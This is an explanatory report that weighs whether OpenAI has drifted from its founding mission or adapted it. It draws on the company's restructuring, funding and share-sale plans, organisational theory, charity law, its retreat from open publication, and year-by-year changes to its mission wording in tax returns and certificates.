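# Whether OpenAI Has Drifted from Its Mission or Adapted to It

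## What is OpenAI's mission, and what is the dispute about?

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. More than a billion people now use its products every week, investors value it at $1.25 trillion, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public, though a charitable foundation still appoints its directors. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The dispute is over whether the company still pursues that mission by new means or now serves commercial and personal interests instead.

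### The basic terms

Researchers do not agree on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system counts as AGI if it outperforms people at most of the work they now get paid for, whether or not it thinks as they do.

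The mission sentence leaves open who builds AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve a safe and beneficial result. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, has likewise said that the true mission is for AGI to go well for the world, and that OpenAI need not be the one to build it. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which critics of OpenAI gather much of the early record, quotes both statements because much of its argument depends on the difference between building AGI and making sure that it benefits people.

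A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money, pay good salaries and control a business, but it may not hand its profits to the people who run it. A charity must also use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. OpenAI's articles of incorporation state that purpose in the words of its mission and rule out "the private gain of any person". Because a charity has no shareholders to object when it strays from its purpose, state attorneys general police it. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets.

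Despite its name, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders who expect a return. Its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests, while an ordinary company's directors answer only for the shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance. OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models, has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit under a new name, sits above it.

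Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Nearly every defence of OpenAI's changes starts from the price of compute.

### The decade in dates

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Brockman and a group of researchers announce OpenAI as a nonprofit that will work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They fear that Google, owner of the leading laboratory DeepMind, will otherwise reach AGI first.
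- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter. It includes the stop-and-assist commitment, a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Musk has left the board two months earlier.
- March 2019: Having raised $130.5 million from donors, OpenAI creates a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors may earn a return up to a cap, and anything above the cap belongs to the nonprofit. In July Microsoft invests $1 billion.
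- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which turns a research laboratory into a consumer company within months.
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman as chief executive, on the ground that he has not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threaten to leave. Altman returns within five days, and most of the directors who voted him out give up their seats.
- October 2025: After almost a year of talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI completes a restructuring that removes the profit caps and makes the for-profit arm a public benefit corporation.
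- June 2026: OpenAI submits a confidential filing for a public sale of shares.

### Its present size, and the share sale

On 29 September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's annual developer conference that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*). Two months earlier, the company had announced its first billion active users and two million business customers. According to CTV News, OpenAI had expected to pass one billion users earlier in the year but met stronger competition.

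Most of those people pay nothing. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, contracts with businesses, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising, which reached a rate of $1 billion a year within 200 days of its launch. Early in 2026, OpenAI said business customers provided a little over 40% of its revenue. In November, Brockman told a conference that they provided most of it (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

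OpenAI estimates its 2026 revenue at about $35 billion and has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. Its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares. These figures come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, which relays Financial Times reporting, and they deserve some caution because OpenAI has not yet published the accounts required of a listed company. Anthropic, its closest rival, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million in its prospectus.

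On 6 November 2026, OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026). That valuation is nearly 50% higher than the $852 billion at which it raised money in March. In September, OpenAI had set out to raise $30 billion at an even higher valuation, but it has since cut the target to $20 billion.

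The share sale itself has moved slowly. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1. Companies file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to describe their business, finances and risks before offering shares to the public. Confidential submission lets the regulator comment on a draft the public cannot read. OpenAI said it announced the filing only because it expected a leak. It had not decided on timing, and it thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

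In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). At the start of December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, after earlier hopes for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has sold no shares to the public, and its filing remains confidential.

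### The two readings

Both sides agree that OpenAI has changed. Some see mission adaptation, meaning that OpenAI still pursues its founding purpose but has adopted new means that serve it better in circumstances the founders did not foresee. Others see mission drift, meaning that what OpenAI actually pursues has moved away from that purpose.

OpenAI's leaders hold the first view. The strongest version of their case is that the mission names an outcome for humanity, and the donor-funded laboratory of 2015 was an early guess at how to reach it, which proved wrong about scale. Altman said in 2022 that the founders had not expected sheer size to matter as much as it did, and that by 2019 they knew the mission would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. They had tried to raise the money that way and failed. If OpenAI had kept its original form and fallen behind, it would have had no hand in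 how AGI arrived. It had already written in the Charter that advocacy alone would not be enough and that it expected to need substantial resources. So it took investors' money, but under a structure that Altman described as having "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

On this view, the products are also part of the mission. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, divide OpenAI's history into three phases. The first was research. The second began when the research became useful enough to sell, and OpenAI learned from how people used it. The third is now beginning, and its main task is to make advanced AI cheap, safe and plentiful enough for everyone. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argue that spreading the technology widely is a protection because concentrated power makes societies fragile. They also want an international body that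 could slow the most advanced development when safety work needs time to catch up, which suggests that OpenAI cares about more than sales.

OpenAI says that compute, research, products and revenue form a flywheel, each feeding the next, and that advertising helps keep a free version available. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor valued the charitable Foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. The Foundation will have more to give away as its stake grows in value.

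Critics start from the same mission sentence but argue that OpenAI should not drop the nonprofit form when it becomes inconvenient. In their view, the founders chose that form because a company answerable to shareholders might one day control the most powerful technology ever built and be strongly tempted to put returns first. Altman explained in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In 2020 he said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture a share of all future value so large that no single group of investors should have it.

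That worry led to the safeguards of 2019, which Altman described to Congress in May 2023: control by the nonprofit, a legal duty to put the mission first, a board with an independent majority, capped profits, and AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. By the end of 2024, the same leadership was proposing to take control away from the nonprofit. Critics see this as drift, in which each step seems sensible to the people taking it, but the protections give way just when enough money is at stake for them to matter.

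People who hold this view want different things. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and took the case to trial, alleging that its leaders had accepted his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business for their own gain. He also owns a competitor, xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in his case in 2025, arguing that nonprofit control had been central to how the organisation recruited and governed itself. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pressed California's attorney general on charity-law grounds and doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit was still acting as one.

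Not for Private Gain, a group of lawyers, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI staff, made a narrower request to the attorneys general in April 2025. The group accepted that OpenAI could have a for-profit arm and raise capital through it, but opposed the plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that plan the following month. Taylor maintains that the nonprofit remains in charge and that the talks with the attorneys general improved the final structure. Critics now argue mainly about how much control the nonprofit has in practice.

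### Three separate charges

The claim that OpenAI abandoned its mission contains at least three separate accusations, though public argument tends to treat them as one. Evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

One charge is that OpenAI used to aim at the good of humanity and now aims at growth, at winning, or at making its insiders rich. OpenAI has reworded its mission more than once since 2015, and those changes are relevant to the charge. The choices its leaders made when money and mission conflicted are relevant too, because an organisation can drift without changing its mission statement.

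Another charge is that OpenAI's means no longer serve its purpose. A person can think Altman and his colleagues entirely sincere and still argue that a company which must satisfy investors, sell advertising and outpace its rivals is poorly suited to making AGI safe and widely beneficial. Judging this claim requires comparing OpenAI's choices with what else it could have done, and with what would then have happened to the technology in other hands, so part of the answer will always depend on events that never took place. The argument in *Not for Private Gain* is largely of this kind, since its central question is whether a change of control would advance the charitable purpose or threaten it.

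The last charge is that OpenAI or its leaders broke the law by misusing charitable assets, neglecting the duties of a charity's directors, or breaking promises to donors. Courts and attorneys general decide such questions on narrower grounds than those argued in public, including who has the right to sue and how long they waited. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions that OpenAI accepted. Their agreement bears on whether the new structure was lawful, but it doesn't settle the other two charges, because a charity can drift far from its purpose without breaking the law and can still do a great deal of good even if it has wronged a donor.

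## How can mission drift be told apart from a change of means?

Any organisation that lasts ten years changes how it works, so a list of OpenAI's changes cannot show whether it has drifted. Sociologists, management scholars and judges have distinguished changes of purpose from changes of method in other organisations, and their work suggests six tests. None is conclusive alone, and they work best when applied to one decision at a time.

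### How organisations lose sight of their purpose

The classic study concerns the German Social Democrats, the first socialist party to reach a million members. *Oligarchy*, a selection from the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 book on political parties, traces how such parties came to be run by their officials without anyone having to be corrupt. At first, delegates only carried out the members' wishes, and members could remove them at any time. As the parties grew, their work required specialists, who drew salaries, became hard to replace and began to decide matters themselves, while members received only summary reports.

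Michels also recorded how the most radical socialists excused giving up democracy within the party. They held that democracy was only a form of organisation and should be dropped if it got in the way of a strong party, because only a strong party could bring about socialism. OpenAI's leaders defend leaving the donor-funded nonprofit behind in much the same terms. They may be right, but any leadership that wants fewer constraints can make this argument, sincerely or not. Michels had little faith in rules as a remedy. He wrote that leaders keep their power even when members pass laws to restrain them, because the laws weaken.

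Michels called this tendency a law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that the tendency exists but denies that it is a law, which seems the right way to use his work. Michels's work gives a reason to look closely at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has drifted from its mission.

While Michels wrote mostly about who controls an organisation, Merton, in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), wrote about what its members come to care about. A bureaucracy needs officials who follow rules reliably, so it teaches them to feel strongly about rules. In time they come to care about the rules themselves instead of the organisation's aims. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole.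 American officials refused Balchen citizenship papers because the expedition had interrupted his required five years of continuous residence.

Merton's idea could apply both to OpenAI's pursuit of AGI and to its nonprofit form. Building AGI, or staying ahead of rivals, began as a means to a good outcome for humanity and may since have become the goal. The nonprofit form was a means too, so directors who defended it after it had stopped serving the mission would also have displaced the goal.

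Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguished two types of business with a social purpose. A differentiated hybrid sells to customers and spends the profit on a separate group of beneficiaries. In an integrated hybrid the customers are the beneficiaries, as when a microfinance lender makes loans to the poor. According to Maretich's summary of their work in *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*, a differentiated hybrid drifts when it spends its revenue on growth instead of on its beneficiaries. An integrated hybrid drifts when its product doesn't reach the people it was meant for, costs them too much or leaves them worse off.

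OpenAI says that ChatGPT itself spreads the benefits of AI, and that the Foundation's stake in the company will pay for charitable work. Testing these claims requires checking who gets the product and on what terms, and how much money actually goes from the business to the charity.

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a break that audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. Audiences judge whether an action fits what the organisation claims to be (authenticity) and whether it fits a changing world (responsiveness). An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other, as the video rental chain Blockbuster did when it stuck to its business model while its customers moved to Netflix. The paper concludes that drift can be good or bad. Good drift is close to what OpenAI's defenders mean by adaptation.

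Grimes and colleagues also describe how leaders manage these perceptions. One method, which they call abstracting, is to describe the organisation's identity more broadly so that it covers both the old conduct and the new, as Tesla Motors did when it shortened its name to Tesla. They also argue that audiences forgive a change more readily when it looks planned. They illustrate these propositions with company histories but do not test them.

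Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) replied in *Anchors Aweigh?* that earlier scholars had understood drift as slow and unintended, and often recognised only afterwards. Calling a deliberate change drift blurs it with ordinary strategy. They also noted that many organisations have several missions, so one audience may see drift where another sees an organisation serving its mission. Their example from microfinance is close to OpenAI's case. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for lending to the poor, attacked lenders that had become for-profit companies. The criticism receded once defenders argued that only public capital could take such lending to the scale required. This shows that the argument had persuaded people, but not whether poor borrowers got better loans. The charge against OpenAI concerns what the company actually pursues, so public anger or approval cannot settle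 it.

### What charity law adds

*Not for Private Gain* rests much of its legal case on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Supreme Court of Delaware ruled on the limits of what the people running a charity may do. Fred Kirby ran a family foundation dating from 1931. He secretly made his wife and children voting members, and together they later removed his siblings from the board. The foundation had also exchanged its main asset, a 15% stake in a company Kirby chaired, for shares in American Express. His siblings and the state's attorney general challenged his control, and the attorney general also challenged the exchange.

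The court held that whoever controls a charity has a "special duty" to further its purposes and protect its property. A decision that clearly endangers either is beyond the charity's powers. But the court said judges may not second-guess the wisdom of decisions that are valid on their face, and Kirby won. The foundation's purposes were broad, covering "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational" work. It held investments and gave away the proceeds, so one portfolio served it about as well as another.

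Whether the ruling helps or hurts OpenAI depends on whether control of an AI company is like a portfolio of shares. *Not for Private Gain* argues that it is not, and that no amount of money could advance OpenAI's purpose more than control over one of the world's leading AI developers. If that is right, giving up control threatens the purpose even at a fair price. If a rich foundation can do as much for humanity as one that controls the company, the exchange looks more like Kirby's.

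Another doctrine, cy près (Norman French for "as near as possible"), governs changes to the purpose itself. It allows a court to redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful, but the new purpose must be close to the old one. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court redirected a bequest for ending American slavery, which had since been abolished, to help people who had been freed. The Buck Trust, a bequest for the people of wealthy Marin County, California, had grown to roughly $400 million when its trustee asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, where it would probably have done more good. A California court refused in 1986 because spending the money in Marin was still possible.

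OpenAI has not asked a court for such a ruling, since its leaders say that the purpose is unchanged. No court has decided whether they are right. In May 2026 a federal jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's main claims, finding that he had sued too late. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) points out that a verdict about timing does not settle whether OpenAI strayed from its mission.

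### Six tests

| Test | Favours adaptation | Favours drift |
|---|---|---|
| Does the end as first written still rank first? | It decides the matter when it conflicts with growth | Growth decides, or leaders restate the end to fit |
| Was the change necessary? | The old means had failed and no milder change would do | Workable alternatives existed |
| Did leaders replace safeguards or only remove them? | A new check does the same job | The check lapses, or depends on the people it should restrain |
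| Has the organisation borne a cost for its mission? | It gave up money, speed or power it could have kept | It kept its promises only while they were cheap |
| Who gained from the change? | Mainly the intended beneficiaries | Mainly the decision-makers and their investors |
| Did leaders say in advance what would count as failure? | They set a public limit and kept to it | They set none, or moved it on reaching it |

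The ranking of ends matters most, but it is the hardest to apply because OpenAI's mission is so broad. A long enough argument can connect almost any decision to the benefit of all humanity. In OpenAI's flywheel, for example, advertising helps pay for the compute that keeps the company at the frontier, where it can make AGI safe. Each step may be true, but the same reasoning would justify nearly anything else that makes money. Saying that the mission comes first means little if no decision could count against it. The best remedy is to judge OpenAI by the narrower promises its leaders made when they explained what the mission required, above all those in the Charter.

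The test of necessity comes from cy près, and it can be demanding. Under the Buck ruling, a change is not necessary just because it would do more good. The test's weakness is that it depends on whether alternatives nobody tried would have worked. Leaders can also create the necessity themselves. Late in 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it converted to a more conventional for-profit company, according to an article on the restructuring by Alnoor Ebrahim, who co-wrote the 2014 study of social enterprises. The conversion then became urgent because of terms OpenAI had agreed to.

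Michels gives the reason for watching safeguards, but old and new checks are hard to compare because they are rarely alike, and a check may have been weaker in practice than on paper. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full power to dismiss the chief executive, but within five days it had agreed to reinstate him. Removing a power that had already failed weakens public protection less than the power's wording suggests, though it also removes any chance of repairing it.

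Giving up a large contract to keep a promise is better evidence of an organisation's commitment to its mission than any statement, because the sacrifice is hard to fake. But outsiders seldom see the contracts a company turned down, and some sacrifices improve its reputation enough to make up for the lost money. A company with a clean record may also just not have faced a serious conflict between money and mission yet.

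Private gain has a firm legal basis as evidence of drift in *Oberly v. Kirby*, where the court said that a person in a position of trust who profits from confidential information is disloyal even if the charity loses nothing. Outside the courtroom, gain is weaker evidence, because it shows a possible motive but not that the motive affected the decision. A change that served the mission might also make the people who made it rich, and researchers who could earn millions at rivals may not work for a charity's wages.

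When leaders say in advance what would prove them wrong, others can check, and it is harder for the leaders to invent explanations afterwards. But nobody in 2015 could foresee the AI industry of 2026, and holding an organisation to an obsolete limit would repeat the mistake of the officials who turned Balchen away. If the limits are vague, though, leaders can always claim to have kept them.

### The retreat from open publication

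In December 2015 OpenAI's founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He worried that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued.

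OpenAI began to retreat from openness in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the whole model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through paid access, though its researchers published a paper describing the model's size and training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

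OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025 by releasing two open-weight models called gpt-oss. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. That October it added versions designed to help developers screen for harmful content.

It is unclear whether openness was ever part of OpenAI's mission or only a means to it. Ebrahim describes OpenAI's original purpose as benefiting society by making its findings public and royalty-free, and Murray and Andhov count open technology among its two founding principles. The founding documents are less definite. OpenAI said in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

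In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the court gave no legal weight to a letter in which Kirby's father hoped that the family would go on managing the foundation, because the foundation's certificate was clear. But it said that such a letter might help to interpret an ambiguous certificate. The phrase "when applicable" in OpenAI's certificate is ambiguous, so Sutskever's email is fair evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw openness as a means almost from the start, which favours adaptation. The email also raises doubts about candour. Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, but the recruits had only the public announcement to go on.

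The case that secrecy was necessary differs from model to model. With GPT-2, the danger was uncertain and the delay was short, and OpenAI ended it when the feared misuse did not appear. With GPT-4, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was a stronger reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said that releasing powerful models openly was unwise. Two years later, OpenAI openly released the gpt-oss models. Before doing so, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of their threshold for high risk. For some models, therefore, total secrecy was not the only safe option, although gpt-oss was weaker than the best systems OpenAI was selling.

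Publication had also worked as a safeguard, because it let outsiders check OpenAI's claims and kept the knowledge from being concentrated in one company. OpenAI partly replaced this safeguard by publishing an account of GPT-4's risks and bringing in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour before release, though it chose what the experts saw. These measures address misuse but do little about the founders' other worry, concentrated power.

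Commercial gain poorly explains why OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, which it announced a month before creating its for-profit arm, when it had no product to protect. It better explains OpenAI's later decisions, when secrecy protected what the company sold and required little sacrifice. In September 2020 Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest backer, obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, while everyone else could use the model only through OpenAI's service. OpenAI did give something up when it released gpt-oss in 2025, since customers could run the model without paying OpenAI. But the release came after Altman had said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had also won wide attention with an open model, which made secrecy less valuable, so OpenAI did not sacrifice much by releasing its own.

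OpenAI has a better record of announcing changes in advance than its critics usually acknowledge. In its 2018 Charter, it said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important, though it set no threshold for withholding work. The staged release of GPT-2 fits that notice closely. The decision to withhold technical details about GPT-4 fits only in part, because OpenAI also cited competition, which it had not given in the Charter as a reason to withhold research. Anyone who counts that decision as adaptation must already believe that OpenAI's lead over its rivals is itself good for humanity.

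## How has OpenAI's written mission changed since 2015?

OpenAI has described its purpose in certificates filed with the state of Delaware, tax returns, its Charter, contracts and blog posts. The aim has always been to benefit humanity or the public, but OpenAI has changed the conditions it attached to that aim, such as openness, safety and freedom from the need to earn a return. Over the years it has cut these from the shortest statement of its mission, although some remain in longer texts that carry legal weight.

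### The founding documents

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation and sets its purpose, on 8 December 2015. It attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it used to register as a charity in California. Under the certificate, OpenAI's purpose was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, OpenAI would seek to open-source it "when applicable", and nobody was to gain privately. Another article irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to these purposes. The certificate does not mention AGI, safety or humanity.

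On the registration form, OpenAI said it would advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and would do so "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and share its plans and capabilities openly.

OpenAI had used much the same language in its 2016 application for tax exemption, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said in the application that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or play any role in developing commercial products. A charity may change its plans, but these stated intentions were more specific than anything in the mission, and OpenAI has since done both things.

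OpenAI (2025) gave a simpler account in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, writing that its founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that this mission "has remained its North Star". The founders certainly had AGI in mind, since they feared that Google would reach it first, but they did not mention it in the certificate or the registration form. The current wording of the mission therefore dates from after OpenAI's founding.

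### The Charter and the amended certificate

That wording appears in the Charter of April 2018. After the mission sentence, OpenAI listed commitments under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for a trustee's duty of loyalty to a beneficiary. It promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe.

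The Charter omits the phrase about financial return and instead warns that OpenAI expected to need substantial resources. OpenAI published this statement of principles eleven months before it created a for-profit arm.

Publishing the Charter did not change the charity's legal purpose. Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces the nonprofit's 2018 tax return, in which OpenAI listed the Charter among the year's achievements and reported no material change to its governing documents. The return still gave the old mission about digital intelligence. For about two years, then, the nonprofit's certificate, tax return and Charter each stated a different purpose.

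OpenAI changed its charitable purpose in amended articles dated 23 April 2020. Not For Private Gain quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The amended articles kept the bar on private gain.

The wording adopted in the amendment had been public since 2018, before any investor had a stake in OpenAI. This suggests that leaders did not rewrite the mission to suit the new for-profit structure and funding, although the amendment's timing looks suspicious. It came thirteen months after OpenAI created its for-profit arm and nine months after Microsoft first invested.

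The new purpose was also more demanding in one respect. The charity could have met the 2015 clause by funding useful research, whoever went on to control AGI, but the 2020 clause required it to care about the outcome. But directors with a very broad purpose can also defend many more decisions as serving it, as the Kirby family's foundation did in *Oberly v. Kirby*.

### Nine tax returns

Each year OpenAI's nonprofit files a public tax return, Form 990, on which it briefly describes its mission. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* is an archive of the nine returns for 2016 to 2024. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the mission from each of them and compared the wording year by year:

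- **2016 and 2017:** OpenAI gives the same goals as on its California registration form, including open sharing.
- **2018:** It drops the sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and sharing its plans and capabilities openly.
- **2020:** "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity".
- **2021:** The goal of advancing digital intelligence becomes a mission "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity. OpenAI had earlier wanted to help the world build safe AI, and now says it will develop and deploy safe AI itself.
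- **2022:** It adds the word "safely", so that the AI it builds "safely benefits humanity". The wording for 2023 is identical.
- **2024:** It deletes all of this and writes that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI spoke of "safe" AI technology in all eight of its tax returns from 2016 to 2023, but used "safely" in only two, those for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 return was the first with neither word in its mission statement.

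The year on each tax return can mislead because OpenAI completes the return late in the following year. It signed the 2018 return, the first without the promise of open sharing, in November 2019. By then it had already released GPT-2 in stages and accepted investment from Microsoft, so the edit recorded an earlier change in practice.

The table compares the texts. For certificates and tax returns it covers only the statement of mission or purpose.

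| Text | Open sharing | No need for financial return | Safety | Wide distribution | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, 2015 | Open source "when applicable" | Bars private gain only | No | Must benefit the public | No |
| Tax returns, 2016–2017 | Yes | Yes | "Safe" | "Widely and evenly" | No |
| Charter, 2018 | Most research for now, less later | No | Yes | Broadly, for the benefit of all | Yes |
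| Tax returns, 2018–2020 | No | Yes | "Safe" | "Widely and evenly" | No |
| Tax returns, 2021–2023 | No | Yes | "Safe", and "safely" from 2022 | "Widely and evenly" | "General-purpose" AI |
| Mission sentence in the 2020 certificate, 2024 tax return and 2025 company certificate | No | No | No | "All of humanity" | Yes |
| Altman's principles, April 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altman and Pachocki's plan, June 2026 | "Open ecosystems", in passing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

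### Did OpenAI delete safety from its mission?

Ebrahim drew public attention to the 2024 return in Claims Journal (2026), noting that it omitted "safely" from the mission and that the change coincided with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits. He added that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products. Willison remarked that OpenAI could finally focus on its need for financial returns. On this reading, OpenAI removed its constraints on safety and financial returns just as they became inconvenient.

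The date of the tax return suggests that OpenAI copied the one-sentence mission onto it simply to remove an old inconsistency. The nonprofit's legal purpose had used that sentence since 2020. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, twenty days after the restructuring, and by then OpenAI had agreed with both attorneys general that the new company's mission would be identical to the nonprofit's.

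OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 omits "safely" from the mission sentence but still discusses safety elsewhere. A page later, the nonprofit says it set up the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a model's release, because it recognised "the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". The form also lists grants for safety research. OpenAI would be unlikely to have kept these passages if it were trying to disown safety, so the deletion of "safely" is weak evidence of drift. Whether OpenAI became less safe in practice has to be judged from its conduct.

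The critics have a better case on financial return. Copying the older sentence also explains how this phrase disappeared, since neither the Charter nor the amended purpose contained it. But this deletion matched a real change in what OpenAI owed its investors. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) opened with a warning to people who invested through that company that the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that there might never be a profit.

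With that warning in force and returns capped, OpenAI could still claim, with some justification, that it was free of the need to generate a financial return. Its tax return for 2023, signed in November 2024, included that phrase. A year later the caps were gone and the company was moving toward a stock market listing. The nonprofit still has no shareholders to pay, but the company that does nearly all the work has them. Repeating the phrase would have been misleading, so removing it made the tax return more accurate, but also confirmed that OpenAI had given up a freedom its founders had advertised.

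Another deletion has attracted less notice. Until 2023 OpenAI said it wanted the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Benefiting "all of humanity" requires wide distribution but not even distribution. AGI would meet that standard if it made a few thousand people immensely rich and everyone else slightly better off. The Charter also omits the word "evenly", although in it OpenAI promises not to concentrate power unduly. This deletion lowered the standard by which an outsider might judge the result more than any other edit to the tax return.

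### The legal weight of each text

The nonprofit's certificate matters most, because it defines the purpose that the directors must serve and that attorneys general can enforce. The directors can amend it, though charity law restrains them. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in California in 2017, the corporation's members voted on any amendment to the certificate, and the directors were the only members.

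Delaware approved the company's own certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The certificate states the mission as the company's public benefit. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had argued that commitments in this document would be public and durable. It urged OpenAI to explain there what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity, but the mission remained a single sentence.

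Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that because neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The company's certificate partly addresses this concern, because OpenAI agreed that the certificate would require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide matters of safety and security.

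How much this helps depends on the decision. If a model seemed likely to cause a catastrophe, directors could hardly argue that releasing it would benefit all of humanity. But suppose a three-month delay would modestly reduce the risk of misuse while keeping a useful system from hundreds of millions of people. A director could defend either choice under the mission sentence. Ebrahim's objection holds for close decisions like this one, which are probably the most common kind.

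The restructuring agreements add outside enforcement. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between the attorney general and the nonprofit. A San Francisco court would settle disputes under it, and it ends only if both sides consent in writing. Its terms on the mission work in three steps:

1. The company's mission is identical to the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit keeps the mission in its certificate "as of the Recapitalization", meaning at the time of the restructuring.
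2. The company cannot amend its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, for as long as the nonprofit holds the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors.
3. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it approves such a change.

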